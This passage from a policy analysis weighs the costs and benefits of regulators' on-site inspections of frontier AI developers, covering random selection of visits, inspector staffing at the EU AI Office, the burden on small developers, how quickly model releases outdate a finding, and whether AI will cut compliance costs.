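| Visit detects 95% | 15% | 0.9% | €4.2 million |
| Visit costs €300,000 | 15% | 3% | €2.5 million |
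| Visit costs €1.2 million | 15% | 3% | €10 million |

The share of developers in breach matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Audit regulators around the world found at least one fault in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Most of those faults had limited consequences. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. If only one developer in 312 were in breach, the break-even value would rise to about €330 million. Visits could still be worthwhile, since a breach that rare is likely to be serious and so worth more to find.

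Counting the developer's staff time raises the break-even value from €5 million to €8.4 million. Adding a week's delay would push it above €70 million, more than any change in the table. Whether a visit delays a release therefore matters more than the size of the inspection team.

The assumption that desk reviews and inspections err independently probably overstates how many breaches inspections find, because a developer that writes misleading documents may also keep misleading records. If inspectors found only 60 per cent of the breaches that got past the desk review, the chance of a breach after a clean visit would be about 7 per cent instead of 3.

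Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accused 5 per cent of compliant developers, they would make 40 false accusations for every 112 true ones, so about a quarter of accusations would be wrong. A developer therefore needs a chance to answer a finding before the regulator acts on it.

### Choosing whom to visit

Visiting every developer after every release, or the same developer repeatedly, would be wasteful. In the example, a second visit immediately after one that found no breach is worthwhile only if finding a breach is worth more than €22 million. NRC staff likewise saw diminishing value in repeat inspections of the same engineering areas.

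A written request is usually the better next step after a desk review. Suppose it costs the regulator €50,000 and finds 40 per cent of the breaches that the review missed. It pays if finding a breach is worth more than €840,000. A visit to a developer that has answered the request satisfactorily then needs a value of about €7.9 million, because fewer breaches remain to be found. This suggests the following rule:

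1. **Desk review for every developer.** Officials read every new safety framework, model report and incident report, and compare each with the previous version.
2. **A written request when a reviewer can't trace a claim.** The request names the missing record, such as the run list behind a published score, and sets a deadline.
3. **A visit when the risk justifies it.** Good reasons are an answer that doesn't settle the question, a conflict with outside evidence such as a whistleblower's account, and a result close to a threshold where an error could cause great harm. A serious incident should lead to a visit without waiting for the earlier steps.
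4. **A few visits at random.** The regulator draws them from all developers, including those with clean documents and those it has recently visited.

The rule depends on the regulator being able to make visits. The European Commission has no express power to enter a model developer's offices, so it would need the developer's agreement or a change in the law to take the third and fourth steps.

The NRC also now inspects remotely where documents and staff interviews are enough, and it designed one of its new radiation-safety procedures to need no visit. Its staff reviewed ten years of inspections of how well plants find and fix their own problems. Those inspections produced 972 findings, and the NRC rated 12 of them white, one step more serious than green, its rating for very low safety significance. None of the 12 came from the large team inspection held every two years. Inspectors were more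 likely to find serious problems during daily work or while following up a selected issue, which is a reason to investigate a specific question rather than make a general tour.

### Why some visits should be random

If a regulator visits only developers it suspects, it can't draw reliable conclusions about the others. The Center for Audit Quality makes this point about the PCAOB, whose inspectors choose audits mainly by risk. Suppose an AI regulator visits four suspected developers and finds two in breach. The rate among the rest might be 2 per cent or 40 per cent, and the worked example would come out very differently at each. By visiting developers at random, a regulator can also measure how often desk reviewers approve a developer that is in breach, which is the only practical way to replace the guess of 30 per cent.

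Random selection also affects what developers write. If inspectors visited only companies whose documents raised questions, a company could avoid a visit by publishing bland documents, while one that admitted a conflict between two test versions would invite a visit. A random draw gives both the same chance of selection.

If the regulator randomly picks two of ten developers to visit each year, each developer has a 20 per cent chance of a visit in any one year and about a 50 per cent chance of at least one visit in three years. The draw has to include companies visited the year before. Otherwise, a company that had just been visited could expect several years without another visit.

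The regulator would learn the breach rate slowly. After five years it would have made ten random visits, and if it had found a breach on two of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Checking a random sample of claims on each visit would produce useful evidence much sooner, since a single visit can check dozens.

### Whether there are enough inspectors

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan's July report, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Counts that cover more of the office are larger. The two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models have 71 people together, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts across them in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The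 whole office employs more than 140 people, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Thirty-six people could run a modest programme. Six visits a year at 2,000 hours each would take 12,000 hours. An NRC employee spends about 1,481 hours a year on direct work, so the visits would occupy about eight people. Desk reviews of 40 releases, at an assumed 100 hours each, would take about three more people. The remaining 25 would have to handle written requests to more than 30 companies, incident reports, technical testing and legal cases. The visits would cost €3.6 million a year, less than the annual fee for one American reactor.

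Inspections are limited more by skills than by headcount. A team that checks biology, cyber and AI research claims needs a specialist in each, as well as someone who can search a developer's computing systems, and two serious incidents in the same month could occupy all of them. Outside experts can help, but Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own unit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office has struggled to recruit, although it had attracted some leading researchers. The think tank Pour Demain wants the Office to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

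Sending unqualified people would be a poor solution. If they found only 40 per cent of breaches instead of 80, the break-even value would double, and a visit that found nothing would still leave a 10 per cent chance of a breach. A regulator with one good team should make three thorough visits a year rather than six weak ones. People trained as auditors, not AI researchers, can still do part of the work, such as comparing a run list with server logs.

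Fees from developers could pay for a larger team. Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. Public companies and broker-dealers will pay $306 million towards the PCAOB this year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Both organisations are shrinking, so fees don't protect a regulator from political cuts. The NRC's hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 this year mainly because its fixed costs are spread over fewer staff, and a small AI inspectorate would have the same problem.

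### Whether visits would burden small developers

A visit that takes 100 working days of staff time is a small burden for a company with 5,000 staff, but it could occupy the whole safety team for weeks at a company with 50. Lawmakers usually address this by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training, high enough that only well-funded companies reach it. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which cost about $100 million in 2023, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. Computing gets cheaper each year, so a fixed threshold gradually applies to smaller companies.

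The regulator can reduce the burden by matching the scope of a visit to the company's size. At a small developer, it could spend three days checking one claim, review documents remotely, and pay its own costs. Exempting small developers would be a mistake if their models are as capable as those of large companies, because a pathogen designed with a small company's model is no less dangerous.

### False comfort from clean results

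A regulator that announces a clean visit may lead the public to think the developer is safe. Even under the example's favourable assumptions, one in 30 developers with a clean visit is in breach, and the visit covers only the claims that inspectors chose to check. The announcement should name those claims and the model version, and give the estimated chance of missing a fault.

The public also has to trust the inspectors, and audit inspection shows how that trust can weaken. Inspectors have recently found fewer faults at the largest audit firms, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the SEC or the PCAOB's new board might be trying to dilute the findings. An outsider who sees only the published fault rate can't tell whether audits have improved or inspections have become more lenient. Yet PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption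 of the 2026 Budget* suggests that if rising fault rates once justified a larger budget, falling rates should justify a smaller one. Inspectors with less money would probably find fewer faults, which by that reasoning could justify another cut.

The NRC had better evidence when it cut its inspection hours. Emergency reactor shutdowns, which inspectors don't decide, have run since 2020 at about half their rate in the early 2000s, and the number of events that could have led to an accident has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Even so, NRC staff warned that without large team inspections "some latent issues may be missed." AI has no comparable record of outcomes, so a regulator would have little basis for reducing visits after a few clean years.

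The regulator could better check its inspectors by planting known errors in copies of old test records and counting how many they find. If they found 12 of 20, the regulator would have good reason to stop assuming an 80 per cent detection rate. The results would give the public firmer evidence than reassurance alone, but they wouldn't measure how well inspectors detect a developer's deliberate deception.

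### Models that change faster than visits recur

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. In the worked example, suppose each new release has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a breach. The chance of breach is about 3 per cent after a clean visit and about 21 per cent four releases later, slightly higher than before the visit. With Anthropic's latest gap of ten weeks between releases, four releases would take only nine months, so a yearly visit that checked only the current model would provide assurance for less than a year.

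Brundage and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of check by how quickly the thing being checked changes. They would use deep, periodic assessments for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, a separate review for each major release or incident, and software to monitor fast-changing details continuously. They would also attach conditions to each finding, which would lapse automatically if any condition stopped being true. In the biology example, a finding could lapse when the team changes its marking code.

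This approach works only if inspectors examine methods as well as results. If the team keeps every run, sets its threshold in advance and has a second person check the marking, inspectors have reason to expect fewer new breaches at the next release. If the chance of a new breach per release fell from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance of breach after four releases would be about 7 per cent. Desk reviewers could then concentrate on whether the developer had changed those methods.

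### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, both argue that AI will soon do much of the work that regulation requires. AI agents could run automated evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents, file disclosures and answer regulators' questions. The cost of reaching a given level of safety would fall as AI improved, which would weaken the argument that regulating early stifles innovation.

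One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can cheaply do the compliance work. Its proponents give the example of a law restricting exports of models that would greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the US Commerce Secretary finds that a tool can identify such models with no more than 1 per cent false positives and 1 per cent false negatives, for at most $10,000 per model. The proponents concede that a dangerous capability might arrive before the tool does.

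Their accuracy condition would be very hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models, a regulator would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find no misses. Far fewer than 300 such models exist. A Secretary who applied the condition strictly might never bring the law into force.

The broader argument is right about some steps of a compliance check and wrong about others.

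| Step | Effect of AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports and answering requests | Much cheaper | The material is already digital |
| Comparing versions of a safety framework | Much cheaper | Software can trace each promise, though people should check its coding |
| Reading and re-marking transcripts | Cheaper, but not free | People still have to check a sample, and computing costs money |
| Matching the run list to server logs | Cheaper once inspectors have both | AI can't find a run missing from every record it receives |
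| Trials with human participants | Little cheaper | Recruiting people and watching them work takes weeks |
| Interviewing staff | Little cheaper | An engineer has to trust the person asking |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Little cheaper | Someone has to answer for the decision |
| Required waiting periods | No cheaper | Software can't shorten a fixed number of days |

METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access to analyse one incident, which gives a rough idea of the computing cost. Prices will probably fall, but investigators may respond by reading more.

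AI could also make documents less informative by making them easier to write. A careful 300-page report used to be some evidence that a team had put effort into its tests, but it is much weaker evidence when a model can produce one in minutes from whatever records it receives. AI can help reviewers too, for example by checking every number in a report against the underlying data, but only if the developer provides that data.

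AI doesn't clearly strengthen or weaken the case for visits. In the worked example, if it helped desk reviewers detect 60 per cent of breaches instead of 30, fewer would remain for inspectors to find, and the break-even value would rise to €8.3 million. If it also halved the cost of a visit, the value would fall to €4.1 million, a little below the original figure.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that companies using approved compliance software might receive fewer or less intrusive inspections, unless they gave the software incomplete or misleading information. But a regulator can't easily discover missing information without looking beyond what the software received, and a developer might be using its own model to check its own work. It would be safer to reduce a company's risk-based visits but leave its chance of being picked in the random draw unchanged, so that inspectors would still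 sometimes compare the software's reports with the original logs.
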